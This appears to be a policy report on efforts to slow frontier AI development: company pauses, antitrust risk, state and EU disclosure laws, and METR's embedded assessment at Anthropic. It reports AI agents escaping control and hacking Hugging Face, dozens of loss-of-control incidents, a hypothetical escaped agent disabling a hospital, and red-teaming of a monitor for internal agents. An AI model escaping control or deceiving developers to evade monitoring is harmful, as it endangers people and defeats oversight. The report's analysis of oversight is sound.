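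OpenAI stopped again from September 20 to October 1, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In August, it had also said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). By November, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market.

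These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop for a few weeks during a race and remain a leader. But they are little evidence of whether companies can slow down together, because each company chose when to stop and restart, and each was responding to a failure in its own systems. A company that reveals a pause only afterward also gives its rivals no chance to match it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than improvised decisions.

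### The September proposals

On September 3, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They wanted the companies to negotiate it jointly and outsiders to be able to verify it. They did not regard the framework as a substitute for government action, but they asked companies to go first because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not say how much the companies should slow down, and their request gave the companies no protection from federal antitrust law.

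Nine days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since around the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and more capable agents could have made the Hugging Face attack catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

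He also said that in 2023 he had seen little sense in a slowdown, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about controlling such behavior. Today's models can, so he had come to support a slowdown and thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed two steps for companies. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, whether or not anyone else did. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He did not quantify those limits.

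Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote only "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. Nvidia sells most AI chips, and a slower race might reduce demand for them.

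Altman soon added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### What the companies have done since

The table separates what companies had done by early December from what they or others had only proposed.

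| Measure | Status | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic | Done, for between about eleven days and several weeks | Mostly the companies themselves |
| Outside evaluators with access like employees' | Begun at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | The evaluators |
| Safety talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Under way by mid-September | Nobody outside, as far as is known |
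| Anthropic's promise to slow if rivals do | Conditions not met | Nobody yet |
| Jointly negotiated pacing framework | Requested by legislators | Nobody yet |
| Joint limit on the speed of development | Proposed by Amodei | Nobody yet |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, also encourages outside evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei turned mainly to legislation and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time.

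Frontier AI development has shown little sign of slowing so far. On November 10, two months after the first essay, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Outsiders cannot tell whether development would have gone even faster without the pauses and the talks.

### Which agreements antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", under which an agreement is illegal if it harms competition more than it helps. An agreement to delay better products could fall into either group. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment,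 and the companies settled.

Safety is not a reliable defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies would have a better argument if they could show that common safety standards made their products more attractive to buyers, which would benefit competition. That argument would be harder to make for a limit on how good the products may become.

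A company takes little legal risk by deciding on its own to pause or by publishing its test results. Shared safety tests are also fairly easy to defend if they are open to everyone and leave companies free to compete on everything else. The risk is much greater if competitors agree on release dates, a maximum rate of progress or when to resume work, and greater still if they exchange confidential product plans or punish a company that refuses to join. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to avoid price and output limits, retaliation and direct discussion of their plans to pause.

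This advice conflicts with what the companies would need from an agreement. Mutual promises backed by penalties are the obvious way to assure each company that the others will slow down, but a court would look for such promises as evidence of an illegal agreement. Independent promises are legally safer, but any company can withdraw its own, as Anthropic did in February.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that a mutual auditor could reduce the antitrust risk, because the developers would not need to communicate directly. This may not be enough, because in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted a cinema chain's terms, knowing that the others had received the same proposal. Developers that each signed an auditor's contract, knowing that their rivals were signing it too, could face a similar claim.

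### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products, harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They seek an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a wider class of customers. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million.

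*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs had no leaked documents and relied almost entirely on the executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as an acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

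An obvious weakness of the case is that companies can agree in public that their industry should slow down without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got worse products as a result. Even so, the suit discourages openness, because the plaintiffs have used the announcement of a conditional commitment and rivals' responses to it as evidence. Such commitments work only if rivals hear about them and respond, but company lawyers may well advise executives to say less in future.

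### What a waiver would do

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss certain safety questions without the discussion itself creating legal liability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Such a waiver would not require anyone to slow down, make promises enforceable, or help companies check whether their rivals were keeping them.

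An American waiver would not apply in Europe, where the same companies could still be exposed. The European Union's Article 101 bans agreements that restrict competition. EU authorities stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception. Constantin notes that the only recent European safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

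In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that is narrower than Amodei's request. It would exempt AI developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). The exemption would help a company warn others about an escaped agent or a new type of attack, but it apparently would not help companies agree to limit the speed of AI development.

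Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. They preferred official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said antitrust agencies lack the authority and expertise to weigh competition against safety, and preferred guidance partly because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

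A guidance letter from the Justice Department does not prevent customers from suing, a drawback the September lawsuit illustrates, so companies that want protection from private claims need a statute. The Defense Production Act already provides a defense against antitrust claims in some emergencies, and in 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Federal officials supervised that cooperation, whereas Amodei's waiver would let companies talk among themselves.

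### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objects that a few firms would write the rules for everyone. The companies in the talks have the most to gain from rules that newcomers find hard to meet. They could, for example, agree on tests that cost a large developer a trivial share of its budget but would ruin a small one, or treat freely downloadable models as unsafe by definition. The coordinated pausing scheme would already bar its members from releasing such models at the frontier. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

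Others question Anthropic's motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic, and Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, compares "frontier" pacing to a moat. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage, and a leader would naturally like an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions.

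Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, answers the charge of ulterior motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He believes the signers he knows are sincere, and suspects that some critics prefer a cynical explanation because the alternative is frightening. Other evidence also suggests sincerity, since many of the signers were researchers rather than executives, and both companies gave up training time during their pauses. Amodei also opposes using a federal law to block stronger state laws or to shield developers from liability, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company that wanted only protection from rivals and lawsuits would have little reason to take that position.

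Gomez's objection holds even if the proposals are sincere, however, because honest people can still write rules that suit their own companies. Alaga and Schuett recognize that a leading developer might abuse their own scheme in a related way, by dishonestly triggering a pause to hold back its competitors. They recommend transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, which would make such dishonesty harder to hide. The details of a limit also affect which companies it burdens most. A cap on automated research at the largest developers would mainly restrict the companies that proposed it, while an expensive test for every new model would be hardest for companies like Cohere. Smaller developers would have more reason to trust either rule if the largest ones did not write it alone.

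## Laws that make developers disclose: California, New York and the European Union

A law can bind developers that would never sign an agreement, and developers don't need an antitrust waiver to obey it. California, New York and the European Union have laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. None of these laws limits how fast AI may advance.

### The three laws compared

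California's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect a year later and copies much of California's text. New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*; the final version lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

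The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance another way.

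| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Made public | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same as California | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
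| Sent in confidence | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Notice of reaching the threshold; incident reports; under the Code, full safety documents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff responsible for critical safety risks | No provision | General EU whistleblower law applies |
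| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

The American threshold is ten times the European one. The training run worked out earlier, at about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about nine times the European threshold but just below the American one. The state laws also count later training, such as reinforcement learning, so they would cover the model if that training used a little more than another 10²⁵ FLOP.

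Both state laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

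A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself, but the law requires it to follow them. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but it must describe the removals and keep the full text for five years.

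The public documents contain little about models that a company has not released. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the regulator agrees.

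European regulators learn more than those in California and New York, and sooner. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, which can be before training ends. Companies that signed the Code also give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The Commission can test a model itself and require its developer to restrict or recall it. The two state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk but do not provide for inspections, so officials depend on employees and outside critics to notice such statements.

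California's AI law protects only whistleblowers who are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments added this limit, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). These employees can report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. The EU's whistleblower rules also cover contractors and job applicants, though they may do little for someone employed in San Francisco.

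### The third state law

The third state law is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in Illinois, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored it, also signed the September 2026 statement by Bores and colleagues.

The Illinois law uses the same thresholds as California and the same incident deadlines and maximum fines as New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies mandatory audits as an important addition. From 2028, large developers must hire a financially independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency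 to verification.

### One incident under all three regimes

Suppose a large developer discovers at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, that one of its AI agents escaped from a test and disabled a hospital's computers, and a patient died as a result. The company already sells the agent's underlying model in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the Code. Both states count a loss of control that causes a death as a critical safety incident.

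| Deadline | Who receives the information | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority | The incident, if it still poses an imminent danger to life |
| March 4, 9 a.m. | New York's Department of Financial Services | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| March 6 | The EU's AI Office | A first account of the harm and the model's role |
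| March 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same facts as New York |
| From January 2028 | State leaders and legislators | Anonymous, combined information about reported incidents |

The European date follows from the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The limit would be two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and then a final report.

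The public and the company's rivals might learn nothing from these reports, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. Officials may still pass them to other parts of government. The first official public mention could be an anonymous entry in a state report ten months later.

If the attack had injured nobody, the company would probably not have to report it to either state unless a catastrophic risk had caused more than $1 billion in property damage, or a model had deceived its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The European deadline would still apply, because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if they injure nobody.

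### What the laws have produced so far

An attack exposed this gap in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York uses the same definition, so its law would probably not have covered the incident either. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

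Investigators learned more by using ordinary legal powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on November 16. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a court to order changes at the company, impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation of the competition law, and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

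OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This points to another weakness in incident reporting, because California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its models badly may report an incident long after it happens and still meet the deadline, or never report it.

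*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards for models at that level. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

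The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A vague plan is harder to break than a precise one, so requiring companies to follow their plans may discourage them from making precise promises.

It is too early to judge the confidential filings. California's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2027, and outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports the state has received or how thorough they were. The European Union's rules have an even shorter record of enforcement, because the European Commission could not impose fines under them until August 2026.

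*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because legislators risk choosing bad rules if they act too early and acting too late if they wait. California proposed stronger rules within a year. But much of the best-known evidence of danger came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and the attorney general's investigation, and SB 53 did not require developers to report the incident that most changed the debate.

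### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace or abolish the state laws, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year, 36 attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Congress left the provision out.

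President Trump then tried to restrain the states through an executive order in December 2025. The order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and threatened to reduce federal broadband funding. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order does not itself override any state law, and that an agency or a court would have to take further action to do so. California also opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into whether the commission could block state AI rules. As of early December 2026, none of these efforts appears to have displaced the three state laws.

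The federal government has mostly offered voluntary arrangements instead. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The White House Accord added more voluntary commitments in September.

An override would do less damage if it came with equivalent federal duties. California and New York can both accept a federal system for reporting incidents if it is at least as strict as their own, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Banning state rules without replacing them would leave American developers with no general duty to publish a safety framework, although those selling in Europe would still have to comply with the AI Act.

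Anthropic proposed a much stronger federal law in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that the company had supported transparency laws when the dangers of AI were unclear, because disclosure would help legislators write better rules later. He now considered the dangers clear enough to regulate AI more like aircraft. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to report incidents promptly and protect their models from theft.

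The power to block a release would reduce the reward for being first to market with a dangerous model. It would do less to limit automated research, because a company could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. The government would at least learn from tests when a model could speed up research substantially, but Amodei did not propose limiting such research until his November essay.

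### How disclosure laws affect a race

A developer that publishes its failures while its rivals stay silent gives critics, plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it. A shared legal duty to disclose removes this disadvantage, which may be one reason Anthropic supported all three state laws. Disclosure is also a much smaller burden than slowing down, so companies can accept it without falling far behind in the race.

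The state fines are too small to change that calculation. Anthropic spent an average of about $2.3 million an hour on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, so California's maximum fine of $1 million equals less than half an hour of that spending. A European fine could matter more, since the limit for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

The laws could make a promise of restraint somewhat more binding. If a company promised in its safety framework to slow down when named rivals verifiably did the same, California's attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise. But the company could first rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which SB 53 could not have prevented.

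These disclosures seem fairly unlikely to provoke rivals. Companies publish most of the required information when they release a model, and by then competitors can test the model themselves. Incident reports go to officials in confidence, much like the compulsory confidential reporting that reduced risk most in Ding's example. The European notice of a planned model would be more sensitive, since it could reveal that a rival was about to take a lead, but it also goes to the regulator in confidence.

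Confidentiality also limits how much reassurance the laws can give. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on each firm finding out quickly when the other starts to race. OpenAI cannot learn what Anthropic is doing from a confidential quarterly summary sent to California's emergency services office. The state would not learn much about speed from the summary either, because it describes risks, not the rate of progress. Officials could help by telling each company whether the others had stayed within an agreed limit, but no such limit exists and the laws do not give officials that job.

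California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also gain the authority to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Such a cap would directly limit the speed of development. It would also give developers a reason to move their research to another state or country, which they don't have when they are only required to publish a document.

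### How far market access carries the rules

The New York law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to do any of these things there, and can owe $1,000 a day if it files late. The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Most developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

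Few developers would give up such large markets to avoid publishing a safety framework, and they would gain little by writing a different one for each market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as an emerging common model for regulating frontier developers. Capitol News Illinois reported the stronger claim that they amount to a national standard in practice. Legislators can also borrow foreign rules directly. A separate Illinois bill would let developers meet some of its requirements by agreeing to follow the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article that provides for the Code.

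A developer that dislikes a jurisdiction's rules can still withhold its product there. In 2024 Meta kept its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. A company with customers elsewhere may accept losing the European market, and withholding a model there does nothing to slow its development.

Efficient developers can also fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, competed with leading models of the time. Training it took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold and 3% of the American one. Newer Chinese models may well be larger, but a developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue would avoid most of the state duties even if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model.

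Enforcement is also harder abroad. Chinese companies often let anyone download their models, so they can fall under the European rules without having offices or much revenue in Europe. The Commission could test such a model and restrict its sale, but it might struggle to collect a fine or examine the developer's unreleased work in China.

These laws cover government projects even less. The EU's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activities from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A government racing for military advantage could therefore develop its most dangerous systems without reporting to any of these regulators.

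## Outside assessors and the White House Accord

The state disclosure laws give officials no power to enter a company and check its disclosures. In 2026 a few developers let private evaluators in. The most detailed result is a study of Anthropic by the nonprofit METR.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the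 data.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capability work. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. This is a serious gap because a company that promised to slow down by moving resources into safety would need such a check to prove it had done so.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR relied mainly on an index that Anthropic had adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks so that it can compare models that took different tests. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then finds the values that best fit the known scores, using

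expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D))).

If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one point better should score 73%. Scores bunch together near the top. A model four points above the difficulty should score 98.2%, and one five points above it 99.3%, so a few lucky answers can hide a real improvement or look like one. Models are increasingly scoring this high on Anthropic's benchmarks.

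METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The table gives its results as multiples of the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

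METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, which would make its recent acceleration look too large, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which implies that some had doubts.

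METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, this would mean that without AI's help it would be advancing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

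### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2, according to Brinsa. The version that METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but considered an overall speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

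The difference matters because a factor of 2 is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Given the uncertainty in any such estimate, 1.97 is too close to 2 to show whether the company had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning.

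METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people have difficulty judging such things accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully.

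These reviews suggest that METR is willing to contradict a company that gives it access, but they don't show how much influence METR has. Five days after METR published its November findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based the decision partly on its own forecasts.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's publications. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability each unit of compute now yields), other intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

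Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic was speeding up but little about how. The redactions make Anthropic's methods harder to copy, but they don't reassure a competitor who now believes that Anthropic is pulling ahead. That belief is the danger in Ding's model of safety warnings.

Governments learned less than they would need to enforce a limit. If an agreement had capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, METR's best estimate would have put Anthropic well over the limit, but 1.5 is the bottom of its confidence interval, and some of the other methods would have put the company within the limit. An official would need the redacted evidence to settle the matter, and even that might not be enough, because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also needed about a year of scores to measure the change, and a company could build a large lead in that time. The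 Chinese government can read only the published version, so it would have to trust an American nonprofit's interpretation of evidence that an American company withheld.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were more open about the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models to study this risk for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Companies seem more willing to share evidence of danger than evidence of how fast they are developing AI, which an agreement on pacing would depend on.

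Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy one another's safety methods, independent scientists could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which assessors were competent. She adds that companies have tried to share such evidence privately and found it very difficult. Her argument is strong for evidence about monitoring or about alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. It is weaker for evidence about research speed, because the details outsiders need to check METR's work might also help a rival go faster.

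A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR's conclusions. This would catch a careless or captured assessor without telling competitors anything new. A foreign government would still have to trust the second reader, so an agreement between states would probably need a reader chosen by both sides.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

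The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would do this kind of work permanently, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic was granting this access immediately.

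The company began with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six working in Anthropic's offices. They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

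These categories are much narrower than the right to redact anything non-public, which applied to the November assessment. It is unclear how much more the public would have learned under the narrower terms. For example, an estimate of algorithmic progress is not customer data, but a company could argue that it reveals something about its models' architecture.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with several organizations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, and has already given outside assessors access for narrower projects. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal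 agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected working systems, but METR had not confirmed this.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks, but their powers are nearly opposite. American bank supervisors can demand any record and order a bank to change its practices, though they keep most of their findings secret. METR can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Even the power to order changes helps only if officials use it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023.

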